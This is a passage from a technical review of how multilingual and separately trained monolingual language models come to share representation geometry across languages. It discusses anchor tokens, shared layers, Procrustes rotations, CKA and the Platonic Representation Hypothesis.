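| Separate layers 1–6 | 61.9% | 43.6% | 37.4% | −22.6 |

In the last two rows, each language has its own copy of the lower layers, and both copies feed into shared upper layers. The top layer has to be shared because the prediction head takes its input from it.

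Wu and colleagues concluded that sharing parameters matters most, and their results for models with six separate layers support this. These models still had all their anchor tokens, yet Chinese accuracy fell almost to chance, so shared strings were not enough to align the languages when most of the layers were separate.

They explain the result by the network's limited number of parameters. If English and Chinese text need similarly shaped arrangements of vectors, the network can use fewer parameters by sharing one arrangement for both languages. Sharing saves fewer parameters when each language has its own lower layers.

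But transfer can collapse even if alignment does not. A head trained on English vectors will fail on Chinese ones if the two sets differ by a rotation, even if that rotation would match every sentence to its translation. Wu and colleagues aligned separately trained BERT models with a linear map after training. Shared layers may therefore put two languages into the same coordinates, while something else may give them similar shapes.

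### Hidden anchors

An encoder's languages still have other things in common after shared words are removed. Dufter and Schütze (2020) looked for these in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, using a BERT with 64-dimensional hidden states instead of the usual 768, small enough to train in under 40 minutes. They trained it on a simplified English New Testament of 17,000 sentences and a Fake-English copy, made by giving every token a second ID. They trained each variant five times and averaged the results.

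Their multilinguality score measures positions directly. It combines the accuracy of two retrieval tests, one for sentences (ρ) and one for single words (τ). Dufter and Schütze ran both at layer 0, before any context has entered the vectors, and at layer 8:

multilinguality = (ρ₀ + ρ₈ + τ₀ + τ₈) / 4

An untrained network scored 0.00, and the standard small model scored 0.70. At layer 8, the standard model correctly matched 97% of sentences, even though the two languages had no words in common.

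They then removed three connections between the languages. Both languages used BERT's special tokens, such as the one that stands in for a hidden word, and these occur so often that they could act as anchor tokens. The languages also shared position vectors, as they do in XLM-R. Finally, during training, BERT replaces a small fraction of the tokens it must predict with random ones from the whole vocabulary, so Fake-English tokens sometimes turn up in English sentences.

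| Change | Multilinguality score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| No random tokens from the other language | 0.68 |
| Separate special tokens | 0.66 |
| Separate position vectors | 0.30 |
| All three changes | 0.12 |
| No parallel text | 0.25 |
| One language's word order reversed | 0.01 |

The architectural variants all fit the training text about equally well, so poor language modelling does not explain the low scores. Position vectors mattered most by far. The artificial set-up probably exaggerates their importance, because a word and its Fake-English counterpart always have the same position in the sentence, which is often not the case in real translations.

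Larger encoders seem to depend less on these hidden anchors. Wu and colleagues trained a variant that gave each language its own embedding layer, position vectors, special tokens, output layer and random replacements. Its XNLI accuracy fell by 4.5 points on average, but Chinese still reached 60.8%. When Dufter and Schütze made their three changes to a full-size BERT trained on English, German and Hindi Wikipedia, German accuracy fell from 57% to 37% and Hindi from 45% to 38%. Their models were weaker and had less training, which may be why their accuracy fell more.

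### Word order and subject matter

Reversing every Fake-English sentence destroyed the alignment, although the reversed language was as easy to learn as the original. Reversal keeps the same words, frequencies and neighbours, and changes only the order. Dufter and Schütze suggest that BERT's position vectors are the cause. The second word of an English sentence corresponds to the second-to-last word of the reversed one, which may be at position 6 in one sentence and position 30 in the next, so no fixed mapping between position vectors works for every sentence. If they are right, a model that encodes the distance between words instead of their absolute position might align the two languages better.

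In the full-size BERT, reversing German word order lowered German accuracy from 57% to 41% and left Hindi unaffected. So mismatched word order substantially reduces transfer at that scale too, but doesn't eliminate it.

Dufter and Schütze removed parallel text by splitting the New Testament in two and giving each language one half. The score fell to 0.25, though the model also fitted its training text less well, which may account for part of the drop. The effect was much larger than the one Wu and colleagues found when they paired Wikipedia with web text, probably because the New Testament is so much shorter. Two large collections will both cover football, elections and recipes whatever their source, while two halves of one short book may have few topics in common.

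### The argument from limited capacity

Dufter and Schütze use a version of the economy argument to predict that a network with spare parameters will merge two languages less than a small network will. The small network has too few parameters to model each language separately, so it has to merge them.

They tested this by training a full-size BERT on the same small corpus. It scored 0.58, compared with 0.70 for the small network. When they also separated the position vectors, the large network's score fell to 0.01 and the small one's to 0.30. The timing of the alignment is also consistent with this. In both networks, alignment appeared late in training, after the fit to the text had nearly stopped improving. In the large network, most of it appeared only after overfitting had begun.

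Other evidence is less favourable. The large network matched sentences at layer 8 as well as the small one did, and was worse mainly at matching single words. K and colleagues found that deeper networks with more parameters transferred better. The two results may be compatible, since a network must be large enough to learn anything worth transferring, and mBERT, which has to represent 104 languages, is unlikely to have spare parameters.

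In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained decoder models on cloned English, which is English with duplicate token identities. With two clones in equal amounts, the model predicted each clone worse than a model trained only on that clone's half of the text. With ten clones, it did as well on each as a single-language model trained on about 1.7 times as much text as that clone had. More languages in the same network led to more sharing, as expected from the capacity argument.

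The balance between the languages also mattered. When the training text was split evenly between two clones, the vectors for equivalent tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.02. With a 90/10 split, it was 0.28. The benefit of imbalance grew with model size, even though larger models should have less need to save capacity. Perhaps the model sees too little text in the rarer clone to learn it separately, so it reuses what it has already learned from the dominant one. For real languages, Schäfer and colleagues found the effect of imbalance inconclusive.

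### New words for a frozen English network

If a second language can fit itself to a network built for the first, the two may not need to learn together at all. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, tested this in four steps:

1. They trained a BERT model on English text only.
2. They froze all its layers, discarded the English word vectors, and trained new ones for a second language with the usual gap-filling task. The layers could not change, so the new words had to take up positions that the English layers could use.
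3. They put the English word vectors back and trained the model on English XNLI questions.
4. They swapped in the second language's word vectors and tested the model on questions in that language.

Average accuracy over 15 languages, including English, was 67.8%. Giving the second language its own position vectors raised it to 69.1%, and adding random noise during step 3 raised it to 70.0%. The closest jointly trained equivalent, a set of two-language models with separate vocabularies, averaged 71.1%.

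Layers trained only on English were therefore useful for Hindi or Turkish. This is evidence of interchangeability, at least for this task, and it rules out explanations that require the languages to shape the network together. Separate position vectors helped here, which seems somewhat at odds with the strong role of shared position vectors in the small BERT. When a model learns two languages together from scratch, shared position vectors may steer them towards one arrangement. Here the arrangement already existed, and separate position vectors let the second language adapt its word order to it.

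Artetxe and colleagues still shared BERT's special tokens between the two languages. An English network might also contain regularities that happen to suit other languages without containing anything language-independent. French word vectors that have to work inside English layers could end up sorted into English categories, as *dedo* was in the earlier "finger" example.

### Decoder models without shared tokens

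By 2020 the evidence against the anchor hypothesis looked strong, but it came from encoder models. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 decoder models of about the size of GPT-2 Small, each on English and one other language. They varied only which tokens the two languages shared: all the common tokens, none, the half used most similarly in the two languages, or the half used least similarly. They measured this similarity with XLM-R. The least similar half includes false friends such as *pie*, which means "foot" in Spanish.

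| Second language | All common tokens | Similar meaning only | Different meaning only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

When the languages shared no tokens, XNLI accuracy in German and Arabic after training on English questions fell to about chance, while English accuracy barely changed. The training text came from a collection of web sentences paired with their translations, which Kallini and colleagues shuffled. The languages therefore covered the same subject matter, but this was not enough to produce transfer.

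For Spanish and German, false friends supported transfer as well as true equivalents did. In the four more distant languages, sharing only false friends made the hidden states of those words more similar across languages than those of tokens with matching meanings. These models still transferred better than models with no shared tokens. A shared token can therefore help a model transfer between two languages even when the model represents that token's meaning incorrectly. Even with no shared tokens, words with matching meanings had somewhat more similar hidden states than mismatched words, but this weak alignment was barely detectable from XNLI scores.

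A syntax experiment from October 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether decoders carry a grammatical rule from one language to another. In "Dogs on the donkey play", the verb agrees with the subject, "dogs", rather than the nearest noun, "donkey". Only some of the models saw sentences of this kind in their first language. The researchers then froze the layers and continued training on English text with such sentences removed.

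When the first language was also English, the extra evidence raised accuracy on English agreement from 56.0% to 61.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The gain was 1.7 points for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. The rule failed to transfer even from English to English when the two bodies of English text had separate token identities.

Removing shared tokens lowered performance by 1 point in an encoder but by 30 in a decoder. Hidden anchors may explain part of the difference, because the masks and random replacements that encoders see in every language are absent from next-token training. But Wu and colleagues' encoders with separate embedding layers also lacked those anchors and lost only 4.5 points. Training length could also matter, since alignment appeared late in the small BERT, and Kallini and colleagues suggest trying longer training. They trained no encoders for comparison,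 so the cause remains open. The early finding that anchor tokens hardly matter should not be extended to decoders, which now account for most language models in use.

### When knowing the language helps prediction

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, offer a different account of what shared tokens do. They trained decoders of about two million parameters on invented biographical facts, such as where and when a person was born. They used two artificial languages, with sentences along the lines of "Alice Brown was born in Berlin" and "Alice Brown *nació en* Berlin". Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. They then tested whether a model could recall a fact it had seen in only one language when prompted in the other.

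Every model recalled facts almost perfectly in the original language. Across languages, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%. The less successful models resemble the imagined network with separate English and Spanish stores of facts, except that their hidden states did reveal the separation. Blum and colleagues measured it with a unification score:

unification = average of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

The score uses average cosine similarity to compare a model's vectors for the same fact in two languages. A score near 1 means that changing the language makes little difference to the vectors. The score had a correlation of 0.97 with recall across languages. The separation appeared early, while the models were still learning the facts.

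One of the two properties of the data that decided the outcome was how informative language identity was, meaning how much it helped to predict the content. Spanish text mentions Madrid more often than German text does, so a network that hasn't yet learned people's birthplaces can predict them better by using the language of the text. Blum and colleagues added the same new facts in two ways, either evening out how often each city and year appeared in the two languages or exaggerating the differences. Recall across languages was consistently worst in the exaggerated version. In the balanced version it improved even when no fact appeared in both languages.

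Language identity is extractable if it is easy to detect. When tokens are whole words, a model can identify the language from a single word. When Blum and colleagues used single characters as tokens and put all the sentence templates in lower case, a model needed several characters to identify the language, and recall across languages improved. Putting one language's templates in capitals made the languages easy to distinguish again, and recall across languages got worse.

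On this account, common tokens help because they make it harder to tell the languages apart, and parallel text helps because it makes language a poorer guide to content. The account also predicts that a language with its own script, such as Greek, will be harder to unify with others. In four open decoder models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, Blum and colleagues found that languages with more vocabulary in common with English also gave answers more consistent with the English ones, with an average correlation of 0.69. As with Wu and Dredze's correlation, related languages could explain some of that. (They also cite K and colleagues as having found vocabulary overlap to be a key driver of transfer, although K and colleagues concluded that its role was negligible.)

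Blum and colleagues' two artificial languages used the same tokens for names, cities and years, so all of these models had shared tokens as anchors. That may matter a great deal. In cloned English, the language of a text gives no information about its subject matter, yet Schäfer and colleagues' evenly split clones hardly aligned. A likely reason is that the next token in cloned text always depends on which clone it is, whereas "Berlin" is the right answer in both of Blum and colleagues' languages. If so, language identity can help predict the form of the output even when it doesn't help predict the content.

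### Documents that mix languages

Web pages in two languages, such as an advertisement for a flat in French and English, are another possible source of alignment. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed these pages, about 2% of the text, and trained 1.35-billion-parameter decoders on English plus French, German or Spanish.

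Translation became much worse, with the average BLEU score, which measures word overlap with reference translations, falling from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the pages that contain translations brought the score back to 20.2, whereas restoring pages that mix languages without translating raised it only to 12.4. XNLI scores hardly changed.

The hidden states help explain this. At layer 12 of 24, a sentence's nearest neighbour was its translation 93.7% of the time when the training data included the mixed pages and 92.5% when it didn't. For single words, removing the pages lowered the figure from 68.7% to 55.1%, and at layer 6 it fell by half. Models trained without the mixed pages also made imprecise word choices, such as *Familie* ("family") for "kids". Whole sentences can therefore align without any translated text, but matching individual words depends on it more.

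All four of those languages use the Latin alphabet, so they still shared many tokens. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried a harder combination in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, training decoders with about 98 million parameters on 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. With ordinary text, English aligned with Dutch but not with Chinese, and retrieval between English and Chinese succeeded only 5.5% of the time.

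Rooryck and colleagues then had a language model translate some of the words and sentences in place, producing text that switches between languages. Retrieval between English and Chinese rose to 61.4%. The models kept this alignment through a final stage of training on text in one language at a time. Words that never appeared in a foreign context also moved closer to their translations, as the anchor hypothesis predicts. Inserting random foreign words had no such effect, so putting the two languages side by side was not enough.

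*Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) found a different pattern in a similar experiment. Mixed text greatly strengthened alignment for English and Dutch, but for English and Chinese it did so only slightly, and only in some variants. The paper measured the cosine similarity of translations instead of retrieval, which may partly explain the difference, because a translation can become the original's nearest neighbour without becoming very similar to it.

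### What the removals rule out

Most of these models are tiny. They range from under a million parameters to 1.35 billion, while the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion and was trained on far more text. If alignment depends on a shortage of parameters, or appears late in training, results from small models may not hold for large ones, whether or not the small models show alignment. Cloned languages are useful because they are identical except for their tokens, but this also means they lack the mismatches in grammar and vocabulary that make real languages harder to align.

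Transfer scores are also a poor measure of geometry. Rooryck and colleagues' mixed text increased retrieval between English and Chinese elevenfold but raised the average score on their language tasks only from 46.4 to 46.7. In the table, an ingredient is "necessary" if the result disappears without it and "sufficient" if the result appears whenever it is present.

| Ingredient removed | Effect | What it rules out |
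|---|---|---|
| Anchor tokens, in encoders | XNLI accuracy falls by about 1 point (K and colleagues; Wu and colleagues) | That transfer always needs common words |
| Anchor tokens, in decoders | Spanish XNLI accuracy falls from 74.6% to 42.7% (Kallini and colleagues) | That common words never matter much, or that matching subject matter is sufficient |
| Common parameters in six of eight layers | XNLI accuracy falls by 22.6 points (Wu and colleagues) | That common words are sufficient |
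| Order of words within sentences | Spanish XNLI accuracy falls from 70.9% to 62.5% (K and colleagues) | That transfer depends entirely on word order |
| Everything but word frequency | XNLI accuracy falls to 34–36% (K and colleagues) | That similar word frequencies are sufficient |
| Matching word order, by reversing one language | Multilinguality score falls from 0.70 to 0.01 (Dufter and Schütze) | That common parameters and matching word statistics are sufficient |
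| Parallel text, in a very small corpus | Multilinguality score falls from 0.70 to 0.25 (Dufter and Schütze) | That identical grammar guarantees strong alignment |
| Joint training | XNLI accuracy is 70.0%, against 71.1% with it (Artetxe and colleagues) | That the languages must shape the network together |
| Documents in two languages | Sentence retrieval falls from 93.7% to 92.5%, word retrieval from 68.7% to 55.1% (Shao and colleagues) | That sentence alignment needs translated text, at least for languages with a common alphabet |

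## Do models trained on one language each arrive at the same geometry?

In every experiment in the last section, the two languages shared at least some layers. A stricter test compares two separately trained networks, for example one trained only on English text and another only on German. They have different parameters and vocabularies, so joint training cannot cause their geometries to match. Any match must come from the structure of the languages, the world the texts describe, or the design of the networks.

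Separate networks will not match point by point, because each starts from its own random parameters, and which direction ends up representing what is largely an accident. Two invented models with two-number vectors show the difficulty. (The Spanish words mean "dog", "wolf" and "car".)

| English model | Vector | Spanish model | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 1) | *perro* | (−1, 3) |
| wolf | (3, 2) | *lobo* | (−2, 3) |
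| car | (1, −3) | *coche* | (3, 1) |

Suppose an English model gives "dog" the same vector that a Spanish model gives *coche* ("car"), but the two sets of word vectors have the same shape. "Dog" is then exactly as far from "wolf" as *perro* ("dog") is from *lobo* ("wolf"). Comparing the vectors directly would match "dog" with the wrong word, but rotating the English set by a quarter turn would put every word on its translation.

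### Rotating one set of word vectors onto another

With real vectors, researchers need a way to find the best turn. Let each row of a matrix X hold the vector for one item in the first model, and let the same row of Y hold the vector for its translation in the second. The Procrustes rotation is the matrix W that brings the rows of X as close as possible to the rows of Y without changing any distance or angle within X:

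W* = argmin ‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The solution comes from the SVD of XᵀY:

XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, and then W* = UVᵀ

A rotation cannot change the shape of a set, so it cannot make two differently shaped sets match. Researchers fit the rotation on some translations and test it on others.

Wu and colleagues trace this line of work to Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), who noticed that word vectors trained separately in different languages form similarly shaped spaces. They used a bilingual dictionary to fit a linear map between two languages, and the map also worked for words outside the dictionary. By 2017, other researchers could fit such a map with a dictionary of numerals alone, or with no dictionary. In the invented example, the three English distances are 1, 4.5 and 5.4, and only one way of pairing the words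 reproduces them in Spanish, which suggests how words can be matched without a dictionary.

If the word spaces of two languages were isomorphic, meaning they had exactly the same shape, a rotation would translate every word correctly. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) disputed that real spaces are isomorphic, and later work found the mismatch especially large between distantly related languages. Vulić and colleagues (2020) also found poor matches when the training corpora were small. More text should reduce the mismatch caused by small corpora, but not the mismatch caused by differences between the languages themselves.

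### Separately trained BERT models

Wu and colleagues extended the method from word vectors to hidden states. They trained separate BERT models on English, French, German, Russian and Chinese, then fitted a Procrustes rotation for each pair on 10,000 translated sentences. The rotated vectors retrieved translations well, though less well than a system trained on millions of translations.

They also built composite systems. For example, the lower layers of the Chinese model processed a Chinese sentence, a rotation mapped the result into the English model's space, and layers trained on an English task produced the output. These composites generally scored below a jointly trained two-language model. The gap was larger for finding names than for parsing sentences, and there was no gap in English–French parsing.

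To compare shapes without fitting a rotation, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA). After mean-centering both sets, the score is:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

A more intuitive way to compute the same number starts with a table, for each model, of the dot products between every pair of sentence vectors. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, each read as one long vector. It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. Rotating a model's vectors does not change their dot products, so the invented English and Spanish models score 1 without first being rotated to match.

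By this measure, joint training made the representations of different languages only slightly more similar in shape than separate training did, and the advantage was smaller for more distant languages. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) also reports shared internal structure in separate English, Chinese and French BERT models.

### Nine languages, nine decoders

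The same question arises for decoders, which depend more on shared tokens when one network is trained on two languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) studies it with Goldfish, a family of small decoders each trained on a single language. The main tests cover all 36 pairs of nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Each model has 12 layers and 125 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text. The models share a design but no vocabulary, parameters or training text.

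Zhou and colleagues ran translated sentences through each pair of models and computed CKA. For sentence vectors, they averaged the hidden states with more weight on later tokens, which in a decoder reflect more of the sentence. For word vectors, they used software that pairs each word with its counterpart in the translation. As a control, they shuffled the sentences on one side, so that each sentence met one that was not its translation. These are the average last-layer scores on FLORES-200, one of four collections of translations they used:

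| Vectors compared | Translations | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences, weighted average | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Sentences, plain average | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Aligned words | 0.38 | 0.03 |

The weighted scores that Zhou and colleagues list for each language pair average slightly higher, about 0.80 and 0.24, but the gap is similar. Translations scored above the shuffled control for every pair at every layer. The gap ranged from 0.39 to 0.58 for English paired with Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek or Amharic.

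The gap does not measure meaning alone, because shuffling removes similarities in length and names between paired sentences as well as the correspondence in meaning. Zhou and colleagues, however, argue that the gap isolates the correspondence in meaning, since shuffling keeps the same sentences and changes only the pairing. The lower score for words may partly reflect differences in word order. When a decoder reaches the German counterpart of an English word, it may have processed a different part of the sentence. Averaging over whole sentences evens this out.

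Goldfish models also exist for 5, 10 and 100 megabytes of text, and CKA between languages rose with each increase in data. The 5 and 10 megabyte models use a smaller network, but CKA rose even where the network size stayed the same, from 5 to 10 megabytes and from 100 to 1,000. Too little text therefore explains part of the mismatch at issue in the dispute about word vectors.

Models also tended to have less similar geometry when their languages differed more in syntax. Across the 36 pairs, CKA had a rank correlation of −0.64 with syntactic distance, which Zhou and colleagues took from a database of grammatical features. The correlation with how poorly the two models predicted text was weaker, at −0.43. The analysis does not separate syntax from common ancestry or geography.

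The Goldfish models might match because they have the same design, so Zhou and colleagues compared five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different research groups, in English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. Similarity averaged 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for shuffled sentences. For translations, it was highest between English and Portuguese, at 0.84, and lowest between Polish and Chinese, at 0.61. All five models are still transformers trained to predict the next token. Design does have some effect, since two English models from different families were less alike in their middle layers than at either end.

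### Retrieval after one rotation

CKA shows that two shapes are similar but doesn't give the map between them. To find that map, Zhou and colleagues took about 5,000 translated sentences for each pair of languages, fitted a Procrustes rotation on 80% of them and tested retrieval on the rest. At the last layer, retrieval picked the right translation 0.2% of the time without the rotation and 88.7% of the time with it. In a test by Libovický and colleagues, mBERT reached 77.6% with no map. The two tests differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that joint training mainly gives the languages common coordinates.

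More flexible maps did worse at retrieval. A linear map that could also stretch and shift the space reached 81.4%, and a small neural network reached 80.9%. Yet both brought the vectors closer to their targets on average, with a mean squared error of about 0.44 to 0.46, compared with 0.69 for the rotation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the rotation does better at retrieval because it preserves angles, which cosine similarity depends on.

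The middle layers matched best. Accuracy from English peaked at 98.1% for French, 98.7% for Russian, 97.7% for Chinese and 92.2% for Arabic, even with the training sentences added to the candidates.

These percentages overstate how closely the spaces match. For the same four pairs at layer 8, the error left after rotation was 79% to 93% as large as the target vectors. Most of the error lay outside the ten directions in which the target vectors are largest. The two spaces therefore have roughly the same shape along a few dominant directions and differ in many minor ones. Retrieval can succeed despite such errors, but it gets harder as candidates are added. At the last layer, adding the training sentences to the candidates lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 77.5%.

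### Moving a fact from one model to another

To see whether one network can use the other's states, Zhou and colleagues tried activation patching between separate models, using 30 countries and their capitals. For an English donor and a German recipient, the procedure is:

1. Run the English model on "The capital of France is" and save the hidden state at the last token of "France" at every layer.
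2. Rotate each saved state with the matrix already fitted for that layer.
3. Run the German model on "Die Hauptstadt von Italien ist" ("The capital of Italy is"), replacing the states at "Italien" with the rotated ones from a chosen layer up to the last.
4. Count a success if "Paris" becomes more probable than it was without the patch.

Pairing every country with every other gives 870 trials per language. The success rate was 66% to 85% across French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. When Zhou and colleagues instead patched in states from the recipient model's own run on the donor country, the success rate was 76% to 98%. Patching in random vectors with the same average and spread as the English states worked about half the time, and patching in unrotated English states worked less often.

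The rotation came from whole sentences, and Zhou and colleagues did not adjust it for the new task. A German network could still make some use of a state from an English network, though the two had never been trained together. This is evidence that the networks' states are interchangeable once a map corrects for their different coordinates.

The bar for success is low, though. A trial would count if the patch raised the probability of "Paris" from 1% to 2% while "Rom" stayed at 90%. The measure does not require the donor's answer to become the most likely one, although Zhou and colleagues describe the patch as flipping the prediction. A patch that makes every capital more likely can also count as a success. Zhou and colleagues dropped the more flexible linear map because of this problem, since it often raised the probability of the original country's capital more than that of the donor's.

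They also chose the starting layer separately for each language, picking the one that gave the best results, which makes the rates somewhat optimistic. When they fixed it at layer 2, the rate from English to German was 79.7% instead of 85%. They used the same fixed layer for six more kinds of fact:

| Fact | Trials | German model's own state | Rotated English state | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
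| Country → capital | 870 | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| City → country | 870 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| Country → continent | 398 | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| Landmark → city | 450 | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
| Work → author | 132 | 54.5% | 47.0% | 17.4% |
| Work → composer | 56 | 75.0% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Invention → inventor | 56 | 55.4% | 69.6% | 39.3% |

Random vectors succeeded from 5% to 64% of the time, so each row should be compared with its own baseline rather than with 50%. For continents, a rate of 53% is a large effect. For composers, 79% is weak evidence because there were only 56 trials and the baseline is high. In the last two rows, the English states did better than the German model's own states, so the "ceiling" is a reference point rather than an upper limit.

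Finding the rotation also required matching sentences from human translators. The experiment shows that a suitable rotation exists, but not that anyone could find it from the two models alone.

### Foreign text in monolingual corpora

A "monolingual" corpus often contains some text in other languages, so a model trained on it may have been trained on more than one language. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) argued that this contamination helps explain why models trained on English can handle other languages.

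Zhou and colleagues checked the Goldfish corpora for English text by running a language identifier on 5,000 lines from each. In the eight non-English corpora of the main analysis, it confidently labelled at most 0.1% of lines as English, or about one megabyte in a 1,000-megabyte corpus. They consider this too little to explain the results, since it is less than the smallest Goldfish model's entire training text. The corpora for less common languages contained more English, up to 1.54% in Swahili.

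The audit makes contamination an unlikely explanation for the Goldfish results. But it labelled whole lines, so it would miss an English title or phrase inside a German sentence. It also did not cover the five larger models.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues present their work as a test of a broader idea from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, even if some learned from text and others from images. The name alludes to Plato's theory that visible objects are imperfect copies of ideal forms. If the hypothesis is right, good models of English and good models of German should end up with similar geometries, because text in both languages is a partial record of the same world.

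The original evidence came from images and text. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured how far the two agreed about which items were neighbours:

overlap = average of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of the k items nearest to item i in models A and B. When k is 10, a score of 0.2 means that the models share two of ten neighbours. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

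In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a stronger version for text. They conjectured that networks trained for the same purpose on the same kind of data converge so closely that a translation between their vectors can be learned without matched examples. Their method, vec2vec, trains a network to translate vectors from one model's space to another's and back. Training rewards translated vectors that resemble those the target model produces, preserve the similarities between texts, and return to their starting point when translated back.

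The method worked well for several models that turn texts into vectors for search. For example, when vectors from the model GTE were translated into the space of another, GTR, they were closest to the correct one of 8,192 candidates 91% of the time. The two models had different underlying networks, and without translation the rate was zero. So the shapes of two spaces can be enough to find the map between them, as they were for word vectors.

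The texts on both sides were in English, so this was not a test across languages. They also came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers, although no text appeared on both sides. Training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. With 10,000 GTE vectors instead of a million, accuracy fell to 1%. It is an open question whether the method could connect an English decoder to a German one.

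### How much the similarity scores prove

Three papers from 2026 dispute what the evidence for convergence shows. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that CKA is above zero even for unrelated vectors. The numerator of CKA depends on the products between each dimension of one model and each dimension of the other. For n pairs of independent, standardised vectors with d₁ and d₂ dimensions, the expected sum of their squared covariances is

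d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

Wider models have more dimensions, which makes their similarity scores higher by chance. Depth can also inflate the reported score, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest result. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score will be greater by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items many times, repeat the whole analysis each time, and find the score τ that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed. The calibrated score is then

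(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below τ. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability, and afterwards 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are near which, but not on the overall geometry.

Zhou and colleagues' results hold up fairly well against this criticism. They compared last layers instead of searching for the best pair of layers, and their shuffled control estimates the chance level. Replacing τ with that estimate, 0.17, lowers their score from 0.78 to about 0.73. Width also can't explain why the score increases with data, because that comparison is between models of equal width.

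A different weakness of neighbour overlap is that it can depend on the size of the collection. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the image and caption test with larger collections. With ten neighbours, overlap fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. If a small collection contains only two cars, each is likely to be the other's nearest neighbour in both models. In a large collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make in the language model. Overlap remained stable when the neighbourhood was always 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently.

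In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) question whether the important contrast is between local and overall structure. They linked all the items in each model into one network with the shortest possible total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links two models shared. This measure of overall structure also rose with capability after calibration. Agreement weakened when they also required link lengths to match. On this account, models converge on which items are related, at every scale, but much less on the exact distances between them.

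These papers compare images with text, but a sentence and its translation share much more information than a photograph and its caption. Koepke and colleagues also found that pairs of models for the same kind of data stayed far better aligned, with overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. But Zhou and colleagues searched among only a few thousand candidates, and accuracy was already falling as they added more. Their results establish that separate models agree on coarse structure across languages, but not how fine that agreement is.

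### Why separate models might match

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on artificial languages. Each sentence in these languages starts as one abstract symbol, which expands into two more specific symbols. Each of those expands in the same way, giving 16 tokens after four levels. Two languages share the rules at the upper levels but have different rules and symbols at the lower ones. Doshi and colleagues translate a sentence by expanding its upper-level symbols with the other language's lower-level rules.

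For such languages, the best possible way to predict the next token is to work up from the tokens, calculating how probable each hidden symbol is, and then back down to the next token. The upper symbols are the same in both languages, so any two networks that follow this procedure will compute similar quantities halfway through, even if they share no parameters.

Transformers trained separately on the two languages behaved as predicted. Their vectors for translations had similar neighbours, and this similarity was greatest in the middle layers and increased with the number of levels the languages shared. In jointly trained models, it also grew with the amount of text. Zhou and colleagues found comparable effects of grammar and data in real languages, and their rotations worked best in the middle layers. However, the theory assumes that languages share their abstract levels, so it cannot establish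 that English and German do, or that those levels consist of meaning.

Doshi and colleagues also distinguish having the same shape from having the same coordinates. They trained single networks on both languages, then trained a linear classifier to identify an upper symbol from one language's hidden states and tested it on the other's. The classifier transferred well only if the network's training text included enough sentences that mixed the two languages. Halving the share of mixed text doubled the total text required. Without any mixed text, the two languages' hidden states still had similar shapes, but the classifier did not transfer well however much text the network was trained on.

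This could explain why Kallini and colleagues' decoders failed to transfer when their two languages had no tokens in common, and why mixed text helped Rooryck and colleagues' models so much. The explanation fits the encoders less well because they transferred without anchor tokens. However, hidden anchors may have connected their coordinates instead.

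## Is the shared space in decoder models English?

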